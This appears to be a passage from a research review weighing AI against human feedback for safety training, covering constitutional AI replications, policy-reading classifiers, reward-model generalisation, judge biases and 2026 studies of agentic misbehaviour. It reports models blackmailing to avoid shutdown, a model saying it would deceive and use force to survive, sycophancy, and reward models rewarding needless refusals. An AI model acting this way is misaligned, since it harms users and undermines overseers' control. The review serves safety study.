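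On this evidence, clear instructions may matter as much as who follows them. Raters given equally precise rules might have closed some of the gap, though they would have needed more training and checking. Mu and colleagues note that Sparrow's developers, who took this approach, collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

### The stronger-teacher objection

AI feedback may work because it passes on the abilities of a stronger model. In Lee and colleagues' harm test, the largest version of PaLM 2 labelled answers for one of the smallest. The small model could have gained from the large one's knowledge of harm, and might have gained as much from being trained to copy the large model's answers.

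Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this idea on following instructions. Open models at the time commonly learned first from answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised a model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But when they dropped the labels and fine-tuned the models on answers written by GPT-4, the results were as good or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude produced the same pattern.

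The test was biased towards AI feedback, because the model that gave the labels also judged the results. Sharma and colleagues explain the outcome with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback can only select among the student's own answers, few of which are good, whereas copying the teacher takes the student straight to the 80th percentile.

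The researchers measured general instruction-following, not safety, and they warn against applying the result to human feedback, because people often choose better answers than they would take the trouble to write. The objection to Lee and colleagues' harm result therefore remains open. Settling it would require fine-tuning the small PaLM 2 on harmless answers written by the large one and checking whether 88% of its answers were harmless too.

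Several results suggest that a stronger judge isn't essential. Bai and colleagues took their judge from the same series of models as the assistant it trained. On summaries, Lee and colleagues replaced the large judge with one the same size as the model in training. The smaller judge matched human choices 62.7% of the time, compared with 78% for the large one, but the model trained with it beat the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% achieved with the large judge. On helpfulness, a model acting as its own judge, with no reward model in between, beat its starting version 66% of the time. The researchers ran neither test on harm.

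Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a judge much smaller than the models trained on its labels. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then had it label the rest. According to a separate reward model, models with up to 13 billion parameters did as well or better when trained on these labels as when trained on the original human ones. GPT-4 compared answers from the two kinds of model on 100 of the test prompts and preferred each about half the time. In some cases, the small model's labels worked better than GPT-4's.

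However, this judge had learned from human labels, so the experiment is closer to cheap RLHF than to constitutional AI. It also supports the explanation of Lee and colleagues' puzzle. A model fitted to many noisy choices can average out some of the noise. When the tiny judge disagreed with a human rater, the separate reward model scored the judge's choice higher nearly half the time. Labels that disagree with people's choices can therefore train a model just as well as human labels.

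The objection matters most to developers of the strongest models. A small team can have a leading model label its data, and whether the benefit comes from feedback or imitation makes little difference to that team. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to imitate, so it needs evidence that a judge can improve a model as capable as itself. Of these tests, Bai and colleagues' comparison comes closest to providing that evidence for harm, though it is confounded.

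### Replications on small open models

Later researchers have tried constitutional AI on models that anyone can download. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied it to Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's model. Zhang used Anthropic's published principles and red-team prompts, and trained on about 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 AI preference labels. The preference training used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the labels, without a reward model.

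On HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by 9.8%. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.3 to 4.3, while the first-turn score fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

The trained model also sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to strings of repeated emojis in the revisions, which the model had learned to imitate. Zhang takes the failure as a sign that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The evidence for that is thin, because the study tested only one size of model and a filter for repeated emojis might have prevented the problem.

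The preference labels came from GPT-4o, and the starting model had learned to follow instructions from GPT-4's answers. This was therefore not pure self-improvement, and the stronger-teacher objection applies here too.

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision without further training. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and first disabled the models' built-in tendency to refuse. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The two models based on Llama wrote revisions that were much less harmful than their first answers, and the one trained to reason before answering eliminated harmful content in several categories.

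Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved much less, often because their critiques identified no problems. Some critiques included ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but added a warning instead of removing the dangerous content.

The authors suggest that the method's success depends on the type of model. But the way they disabled refusals also did more damage to the two weaker performers, which could explain the difference. Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while the Llama models' scores barely changed. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that every model able to follow instructions can also criticise itself.

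The two studies show that parts of the constitutional method can reduce harmful answers in small models, with side effects. Neither trained a comparison model on human labels, so they can't show whether RLHF would have done better.

### What the tests can support

The evidence is good enough to justify replacing crowdworkers' labels with an AI judge's for familiar harms. Researchers at three companies used different models, instructions and measures, and found no loss of safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an April 2026 review, also says AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but warns about bias and overconfidence in the judge. Judges have improved since these experiments, and Lee and colleagues found that larger judges matched human choices about summaries more often, so a test with a current model would probably favour AI labels more.

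The size of AI labels' advantage is much less certain. The largest measured advantage, 12 points in Lee and colleagues' harm test, also reflects a larger model's knowledge and possibly more refusals. The human labels in that test were a weak baseline, because crowdworkers produced them under instructions that Anthropic later changed. Lee and colleagues say that in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, the standard should be trained experts following strict policies.

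None of these comparisons shows which method handles unseen harms better, because all the researchers except Zhang drew their tests from the same sources as their training data. Bai and colleagues describe their test conversations as distinct from the training conversations but similar in distribution. Lee and colleagues used prompts held out from their training dataset. Mu and colleagues wrote their policy for four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) before training began. Zhang tested on a separate collection of prompts, but did not choose it for containing new kinds of harm and had no RLHF model to compare.

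Testing a model on randomly held-out prompts shows whether it has merely memorised its training examples, but not how it handles new kinds of harm, because a category missing from the dataset is also missing from the test. A rare category has little effect on the result. If 1% of Lee and colleagues' test prompts had concerned emotional dependence on a chatbot, a model that handled all of them badly could still have scored 99%.

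## Whether AI and human raters recognise harms nobody labelled

A judge can steer training away from a new harm only if it ranks the harmful answer lower. AI judges do this fairly well when people have long discussed the harm and the instructions are simple. In 2023, a reward model trained on AI labels and one broad principle recognised ordinary harms better than a reward model trained on human labels of those harms. AI judges are less reliable when they apply a long policy or an unfamiliar concept. Human labels can also mislead a reward model on subjects the raters never saw. Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would withhold one category of harm from both the AI labels and the human labels and compare the results.

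### What models recognised in 2022

Before letting a model replace crowdworkers, Bai and colleagues checked whether it could identify harm. Their main test used 438 pairs of answers, the 221 older ones and the 217 harder ones. Language models that had never trained on harm labels had to choose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers compared them with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels. The largest language models, at 52 billion parameters, were approaching the reward models' accuracy when they reasoned before answering, and the trend suggested that larger ones would match it.

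Two other tests used conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers. In one, models judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in 254 conversations, split evenly between the two. In the other, they sorted 287 examples into nine categories of harm, where guessing would be right about 11% of the time. More capable models did better, again without any harm labels.

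Nobody had labelled these harms for the models, but the harms were hardly new, since pretraining text contains long discussions of racism, theft and drug-making. The researchers' selection also favoured clear cases, because they kept a conversation among the 254 only if the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had each given it the lowest or highest possible score for harm. A new kind of harm is more likely to start as a borderline case. The nine categories were the ones crowdworkers had used most often, which excluded rare harms. Each category also had only about 32 examples, so a model that is right 80% of the time would typically score between 73% and 87% on a single category.

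Bai and colleagues' experiment couldn't show that a few principles cover most harms, even though adding principles barely changed how harmless the revisions were. The red-team prompts stayed the same, and the reward model that scored the revisions had learned from human labels. If an extra principle had removed a harm that the human raters overlooked, the score might not have risen.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

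In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a broad principle can cover harms that no specific rule names. They studied statements an AI might make about itself, because training on human feedback had reduced openly harmful answers without reliably removing these subtler ones. For example, when they asked a model trained for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, it answered that it would keep the thing secret, mislead others and use force if necessary.

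The researchers chose five traits an AI might show: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They had an AI judge with 175 billion parameters label pairs of answers, then trained three reward models on the labels.

| Reward model | Principles given to the judge | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|
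| Specific | Four for each of the five traits | 98,777 about the five traits |
| Broad, same questions | Nine wordings of "do what's best for humanity" | The same questions and answers |
| Broad, wider questions | The same nine wordings | 97,706 about a longer list of traits |

The first two differ only in their principles, so any difference in performance must come from the principles. Under a typical specific principle, the judge had to choose the answer that showed less desire for power and control, and under a typical broad one, the answer that posed less of a threat to humanity.

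Kundu and colleagues tested the reward models on nine sets of questions related to the five traits, most with 1,000 questions each. One question was whether the AI would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. A reward model passed if it gave "no" a higher score than "yes".

The broad models came close to the specific one on some traits and were slightly worse on average. They did worst on self-identity, choosing the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity.

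Reward models with up to 52 billion parameters learned little from labels based on a broad principle, while those with 175 billion did well. The same large judge labelled the data for all of them, so the smaller models failed to learn a distinction that was already in their labels. A developer who relies on a broad principle therefore needs a capable reward model as well as a capable judge.

The researchers then tested the reward models on ordinary harms, such as abusive language and help with crimes, which none of the three had trained on. One test used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had all agreed on the less harmful one, and the other used the 438 pairs from 2022. Both broad models did better than the specific one on both tests. Training on the wider questions further improved the recognition of harm. As the specific models grew, they became better at recognising the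 five traits but worse at recognising ordinary harms.

This is good evidence that a broad principle helps a reward model recognise harms outside its training data. It also shows that varied questions matter, separately from the principle. But the principle "good for humanity" can miss harms that affect one person at a time. The broad models recognised most of 14 further traits but did poorly on neuroticism. A judge using the same principle might also find little wrong with an answer that makes a lonely user slightly more dependent on a chatbot.

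A broad principle leaves its interpretation to the AI, which Kundu and colleagues call a potentially huge problem. They found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, and Caputo also treats the choice between broad and specific principles as a trade-off. A developer can use both, with a broad principle for harms nobody has thought of and specific ones for harms the judge is known to miss.

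### Classifiers that read a policy

Since 2023, developers have built many guardrails, classifiers that flag unsafe text written by users or models. Older guardrails sort text into fixed categories and perform poorly on rules written for another purpose. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests several guardrails on 27 rules based on the European Union's AI Act, using an F1 score that combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The first three generations of Meta's Llama Guard averaged 0.13, 0.48 and 0.50. The third, a small version with one billion parameters, scored between 0.47 and 0.55 on every rule. Random guessing would score about 0.50 if half the examples broke the rule.

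Newer guardrails read a written policy each time they run, much as an AI judge reads a constitution, so a developer can cover a new harm by adding a sentence to the policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 1,000 conversations from ten areas such as fraud, privacy and defamation. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to list every rule that the conversation broke.

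The easiest policies had about 16 rules that a model could check one by one. The next level added exceptions that can excuse a violation and conditions that can make acceptable behaviour a violation. At the hardest level, the researchers rewrote the policies using invented concepts and terms, so a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety. The table shows how often models identified exactly which rules were broken.

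| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

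The last model is an open guardrail from OpenAI, built to apply any policy it is given. It applied single rules fairly well but failed almost completely on a long policy with exceptions. The 2022 constitutional method avoided this problem by giving the judge one principle at a time.

These scores look worse than the judgments behind them, because a single mistake about any rule counts as failure. Zhang and colleagues also report a disagreement rate:

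disagreement = (broken rules missed + rules wrongly flagged) / (rules that were broken, flagged or both)

For GPT-5.5, it was 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8% at the three levels. If the model missed rules about as often as it wrongly flagged them, it made roughly 0.6 mistakes among 16 rules, 1.0 among 29 and 2.5 among 33. That is an error rate per rule of about 4% at the first two levels and 7% to 8% at the third. On this estimate, exceptions added mistakes mainly by making the policies longer, while unfamiliar concepts about doubled the error rate per rule.

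More reasoning helped most with the invented concepts. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased a more lenient matching score by 14.5 percentage points at the hardest level and made little difference at the easiest. Models released since June 2026 would probably do better. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because other models wrote and labelled the policies, and human experts agreed with them on just over 90% of the samples they reviewed.

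The hardest level shows how well a model applies a new standard, but the conversations were still about familiar harms. The level is also artificially hard, because a developer who discovers a new harm can describe it in ordinary words.

#### Whether the classifier follows the text

A guardrail can give the right verdict without using the policy, if it has learned which kinds of text usually break rules. *LPG* (2026) describes a check that deletes only the rule a conversation breaks. The conversation then complies with the policy, so the verdict should change to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply policies, changed its verdict in only 36%.

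With the whole policy removed, all three models called nearly everything safe. Small models like these seem to depend on someone naming the harm first. But some application rules forbid things that are harmless elsewhere, so a model that calls something safe without a policy isn't always wrong.

Researchers have built similar tests for images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same picture. It gives credit only if the classifier gets both right, so a classifier that ignores the policy would fail every pair. It also keeps some policy definitions out of training.

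### Reward models beyond their labels

In RLHF, what happens on an unlabelled harm depends on what the reward model has learned from other subjects.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at choosing the less harmful answer. These models had learned to reward answers that did what the user asked, and the answer that best complies with a red-team prompt is often the most harmful. Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels solved the problem, and larger reward models depended less on the exact mixture.

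That experiment left out nearly all harm labels at once. Leaving out a single category should do less damage, because a reward model that has seen labels on violence and fraud may have learned something general about harm. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) indirectly supports this. It used a model to write pairs of answers in eight areas of advice, including medicine, personal finance and home safety, and trained reward models to prefer the harmful answer. With only 1,000 pairs, this preference spread to general questions outside the eight areas, while a harmless control preference did not.

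If a preference for harmful answers can spread this way, a preference against them might too, though the experiment didn't test that and used no human labels. The experiment also shows a risk in relying on labels from a few topics, since bad labels about medicine could make a reward model score legal advice less accurately. Reward models were more susceptible to this than language models trained on the same pairs.

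A reward model can also generalise wrongly from accurate labels. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that a reward model for Anthropic's human harmlessness data rewarded refusals to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training, penalised the same refusals. The first model had apparently learned to reward refusals whatever the question.

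Such a reward model would score very well on a test containing only harmful requests, even if the harm were new. To find out whether the model recognises the harm itself, a developer also needs to test it on harmless requests about the same subject. For example, the test could include a worried parent's questions about the signs of an eating disorder as well as requests for help hiding one.

Having little training data on a type of harm also affects how the trained model behaves. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), after standard preference training, 29.7% of answers were harmful in categories with under 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the others.

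#### Detecting that a request is unfamiliar

Another approach is to detect that a request is unusual, without deciding whether it is harmful. An out-of-distribution detector learns what ordinary requests look like and flags those that are very different. In their 2022 work on RLHF, Anthropic's researchers used this method to reject most strange and harmful requests, with few or no examples of harmful ones. Its advantage over labels is that nobody has to list the harms in advance.

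A detector of unusual requests can flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones that look ordinary, and both kinds are common. It might flag a question about medieval plumbing but miss a user who writes every night, in everyday language, that they would rather talk to the assistant than see their friends. Detection may also work less well on real harms than on red-team prompts, if crowdworkers who are trying to provoke a model write in a recognisable way. Detection seems better suited to choosing cases for people to examine than to deciding what the model should do.

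### What human raters notice

Dung and Mai point out that RLHF assumes raters recognise good behaviour when they see it. Disagreement between raters gives some idea of how often they don't. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers often disagreed, even on red-team prompts and requests for help that people had chosen themselves.

Lee and colleagues had three people assess each set of answers and measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when their rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It came out between 0.6 and 0.7. For m raters, W is related to the average correlation between two raters' rankings:

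average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With three raters, a W of 0.6 to 0.7 means an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.55. The researchers call this reasonable agreement, but the raters could still have disagreed on many particular answers. W also applies to rankings, whereas the study's harm ratings were separate yes-or-no judgments.

Researchers often discard examples that raters disagree on. Kundu and colleagues kept only pairs of answers on which four crowdworkers agreed. If each crowdworker independently picks the less harmful answer 75% of the time, all four will agree on about 32% of pairs and be right on 99% of those. Discarding the other two-thirds makes sense for measuring accuracy on known harms, but it would hide a new harm that only some people recognise. If one rater in five sees that an answer encourages an unhealthy attachment, four raters will rarely all choose against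 it, and a majority vote will usually favour it.

#### When users approved of a harm

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

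Flattery is hard to catch with thumbs-up ratings because the person it harms may enjoy it. Users rate an answer by whether they like it at that moment, and the effects of a bad decision may only appear weeks later. A thumbs-up is also a much weaker form of human judgment than a trained rater's answer to a question about harm. The expert testers did notice something, which suggests people could recognise the problem when they had time and were looking for it.

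The episode is therefore stronger evidence against using approval as a stand-in for safety than against human judgment in general. An AI judge asked which answer the user would prefer could make the same mistake. A principle against flattery might have helped, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

### Order, style and surface features

AI judges sometimes choose an answer for its position rather than its meaning. Lee and colleagues showed judges each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order, and counted how often a judge chose the same position both times. The largest version of PaLM 2 did so for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest nearly always chose the first summary, and the other two nearly always chose the second.

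Position bias may explain most of the smallest judge's loss in accuracy. From largest to smallest, the three judges matched human choices 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of the time. If verdicts that follow position are right half the time by chance, the judges' accuracy on the remaining pairs is about 84%, 80% and 79%, so the smallest judge was nearly as accurate as the middle one when it responded to the text.

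Averaging the results from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of this error. A judge may also favour writing that resembles its own, and this bias is harder to cancel because an answer's style can't be swapped as easily as its position. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this kind of bias when they built SafePyramid by never letting a model check a policy it had written. Constitutional AI offers less protection, because the judge and the model that writes the answers may come from the same series.

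Surface features can mislead a judge too. In the SafePyramid tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes reacted to a word regardless of how the chatbot had used it. It could treat quoting or denying a harmful claim as endorsing it.

Kundu and colleagues may have seen a related problem in training. Their reward models learned more from answers written by a model with 6.4 billion parameters than from answers by one with 175 billion. They suspect that two answers from the larger model often meant much the same and differed mainly in structure, so the judge had little else to choose by and the reward model learned patterns unrelated to harm. Raising the randomness of the larger model's answers had a negligible effect, perhaps because it changed their wording but not their content.

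#### Whether these errors grow on unfamiliar harms

Nobody seems to have measured order bias separately for familiar and unfamiliar harms, and Lee and colleagues' figures come from summaries. But there is a simple reason to expect more order bias when the harm is unfamiliar. Suppose a judge's preference is the sum of its evidence about harm and a fixed bias of one point towards whichever answer comes first, and the logistic function from the reward model turns that sum into a probability. The table compares a familiar harm, where the evidence favours the safer answer by three points, with an unfamiliar one, where the margin is half a point.

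| Kind of harm | Safer answer shown first | Safer answer shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 88% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar | 82% | 38% | 60% |

The bias is the same size in both rows, but it reverses the verdict only when the evidence is weak. Averaging still gives the right direction here, at 60%. If the bias came from an answer's confident tone instead, it would favour that answer in both positions, and averaging would not remove it.

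Developers can also swap the order of the answers in each category and measure how often the AI judge's verdict changes, without any human labels. A high rate would suggest that the judge is poor at recognising harmful answers in that category. A low rate would be less informative, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

Worked examples may matter more for judging harm than for other tasks. Two examples raised the PaLM 2 judge's agreement with human raters on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but slightly lowered it on summaries and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model may already have understood those other tasks well enough. Nobody can give a judge examples of a harm that has not been identified. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical review, lists a shift in the kind of material being judged as one way an AI judge can distort training.

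### The nearest thing to a direct trial

A direct trial would remove one category of harm, such as self-harm, from a set of comparisons, have people and an AI judge label the same remaining pairs, train a reward model on each set of labels, and test both models on the missing category. No published study appears to have done this. Kundu and colleagues came closest by comparing their reward models with one trained on human labels of helpfulness and harmlessness. All the models had 175 billion parameters.

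One comparison used the 14 further traits that neither the five-trait AI labels nor the human labels targeted, including a desire for wealth, the belief that the end justifies the means, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The specific AI-labelled model recognised all 14 with reasonable success, and the researchers report that it did significantly better than the human-labelled model.

But the two models had learned from different questions as well as different labellers. The AI judge had labelled answers about an AI's own ambitions, which is close to the subject of the test, while the crowdworkers had mostly labelled attempts to draw out insults or help with crimes. Other results suggest that this difference mattered. A reward model that combined human helpfulness labels with AI harm labels based on the 2022 principles also did significantly worse than the specific model on the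 traits that Kundu and colleagues targeted. An AI judge was evidently not enough when the principles and questions concerned other subjects.

The second comparison is more favourable to AI labels. The human-labelled model should have had the advantage on the 500 pairs about ordinary harms, since it was trained on exactly that subject. The broad model with wider questions had no labels on ordinary harms and still beat it, which surprised the researchers. The difference in questions can't easily explain this result, because it favoured the human-labelled model.

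The noise and bias towards evasive answers in Anthropic's old human labels may partly explain why the reward model trained on them lost, because the test used only pairs on which four people agreed. A reward model trained on cleaner human labels might have won. People did not judge the 14 traits directly in either comparison, so the results show how far existing human labels generalise to new subjects, but not whether a person would recognise a new harm on first seeing it.

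## Whether the trained model behaves well in situations its training did not cover

A judge that recognises a new harm is useful only if the model it trains avoids that harm, even in situations the training didn't cover. In several experiments published in 2026, developers improved models' behaviour in such situations by adding reasons for good behaviour, documents about the character they wanted, or rewards for particular virtues to the training. In other experiments, such changes had little benefit, or a small amount of contrary training could undo it. None of the 2026 experiments by Anthropic or OpenAI compares human labels with AI labels, so we can't tell from them which kind leads to better behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

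### Claude 4 and the missing tools

In the blackmail tests, a model handling a fictional company's email learns that the company plans to shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's blackmail. Harmlessness training might have rewarded it by mistake, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with patterns from pretraining.

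They now think the third explanation is largely right. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did changing what the model had read about AIs while keeping its later training the same. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests the model was partly continuing a story about some other AI instead of acting as the assistant Anthropic had trained. Reinforcement learning for harmlessness also made models better behaved. That is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because those runs used only training environments aimed at harmlessness.

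This failure is evidence that narrow coverage is dangerous, but not that human labels are worse than AI labels. Kutasov and colleagues call most of Claude 4's data "standard chat-based RLHF data", which could include AI labels, since RLAIF is a kind of RLHF and Anthropic had published constitutional AI in 2022. If an AI judge supplied some of the harm labels, the failure is evidence against both methods. Even if people supplied them all, an AI judge labelling the same chats would have found no blackmail by email to penalize.

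### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Anthropic's first remedy was to train on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competitor. The researchers used an AI judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well.

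The researchers then improved the answers, without changing what the assistant did, by adding an instruction to the prompt when they generated the transcripts. They removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. In one of the resulting transcripts, the assistant considers falsifying performance data that it thinks will lead to an unfair decision, but concludes that this would be deceptive and that it should object openly instead. In a transcript generated without the instruction, the assistant also rejects sabotage, but spends most of its analysis on its own goals.

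Training on the reasoned answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts, so the gain didn't come from having more examples.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, answers that reason about values | About 29 million | About 3% |
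| The same kind of near-copies, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

The advice data was less like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and only gives advice. For example, a power grid's security architect asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The assistant explains the trade-offs and suggests keeping human approval for the most disruptive measures, but leaves the exact threshold to the people responsible for the grid. Training on this data matched the results of training on the largest set of near-copies, which was 28 times as large. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

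A developer who trains a model on near-copies of a test can also lose the ability to detect a problem without doing much to solve it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

The final rewrite accounts for nearly all of the effect of the advice data. In that step, a fresh copy of Claude reads the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the assistant's answer to fit it better. This step closely resembles the revision stage of the 2022 method, and its success supports using written principles to produce training data. However, the comparison doesn't separate the constitution's influence from the benefit of a second draft.

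Blackmail for self-preservation was also a known concern by this stage. To produce the advice data, the researchers started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. They then had a model derive relevant principles from the constitution. The experiment therefore shows that what a model learns from chat can carry over to a new setting, but not that the same data would prevent a kind of harm nobody had thought of.

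### Documents and stories about the intended character

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents written to resemble pretraining text instead of chat transcripts. Some are blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution. Others are fictional stories about AIs that follow it. Many of the stories describe ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and none are about blackmail. They give the AI's reasons and show it setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm.

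Training on a large, well-constructed set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. More documents helped, up to the largest set tested, about 350 million tokens. The starting rate is higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because this test measured only blackmail and used a different starting model.

Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. The researchers suspect that models learn facts mostly from documents and learn how an assistant behaves from chat. Training on chat about unfamiliar facts might therefore teach a model that assistants make things up. Even after training on the documents, models gave somewhat different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still had this gap.

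Researchers trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning for harmlessness to see whether this would erase the gains from earlier training on constitution documents. Three versions had first learned from those documents, while the fourth had seen only generic chat and tool-use data. The advantage of the documents survived, and reinforcement learning improved the models further. This result is encouraging but limited, because the later training promoted the same kind of behavior as the documents.

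More varied reinforcement learning also helped, but less. Anthropic's simple harmlessness environments mostly contained a user's harmful request with little or no background. The researchers kept the requests but added descriptions of tools and more complex background instructions, some of them written to make the harmful request look acceptable. Models trained on a mix that included these environments improved slightly faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, although they never needed the tools.

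Kutasov and colleagues are cautious about how far these results extend. They tested a limited number of scenarios, mostly on small and mid-sized Claude models, and can't fully explain why some of the methods work. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Anthropic also changed its training data, environments and rewards in other ways between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single method. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on 14 models from six developers, including Opus 4.5 and later Claude models, to look for serious misbehaviour by agents, and described four kinds of failure.

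### The same examples, different lessons

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one explanation, and a model might learn the wrong one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tried to control which explanation a model learns by adding a midtraining stage between general pretraining and later training on examples of desired behaviour. In this stage, the model reads a varied set of model-written documents about a specification, a text that sets out how it should behave and why.

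In their simplest experiment, the researchers wrote two specifications for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second by a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

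Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a simplified picture of why this works. For two explanations A and B of a set of examples,

odds of A over B after the examples = odds before × P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)

If both explanations predict the cheese preferences equally well, the fraction is 1 and the examples don't change the odds. The model then generalises according to the explanation it already favoured. Midtraining changes the starting odds. A language model doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but the formula also helps to explain when midtraining fails.

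#### A comparison with deliberative alignment

Li and colleagues then tested the method on the problem of AI agents that harm people to avoid being replaced. Their specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They fine-tuned on single exchanges with a user but tested on long tasks with tools.

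The study compared midtraining with a version of deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024 that teaches a model to reason through a written safety specification before it answers. Developers give the model the specification and have it write out its reasoning and answer. They then fine-tune the model on the good results, with the specification removed from the prompts, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules by itself. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour. In the reinforcement learning stage of the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, only the model that judged the answers was given the principles.

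| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on reasoning and answers | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The table shows how often the models took harmful actions. Midtraining and fine-tuning together worked much better than either alone, so the documents and the examples seem to have different effects. The middle column reproduces only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's full method would work.

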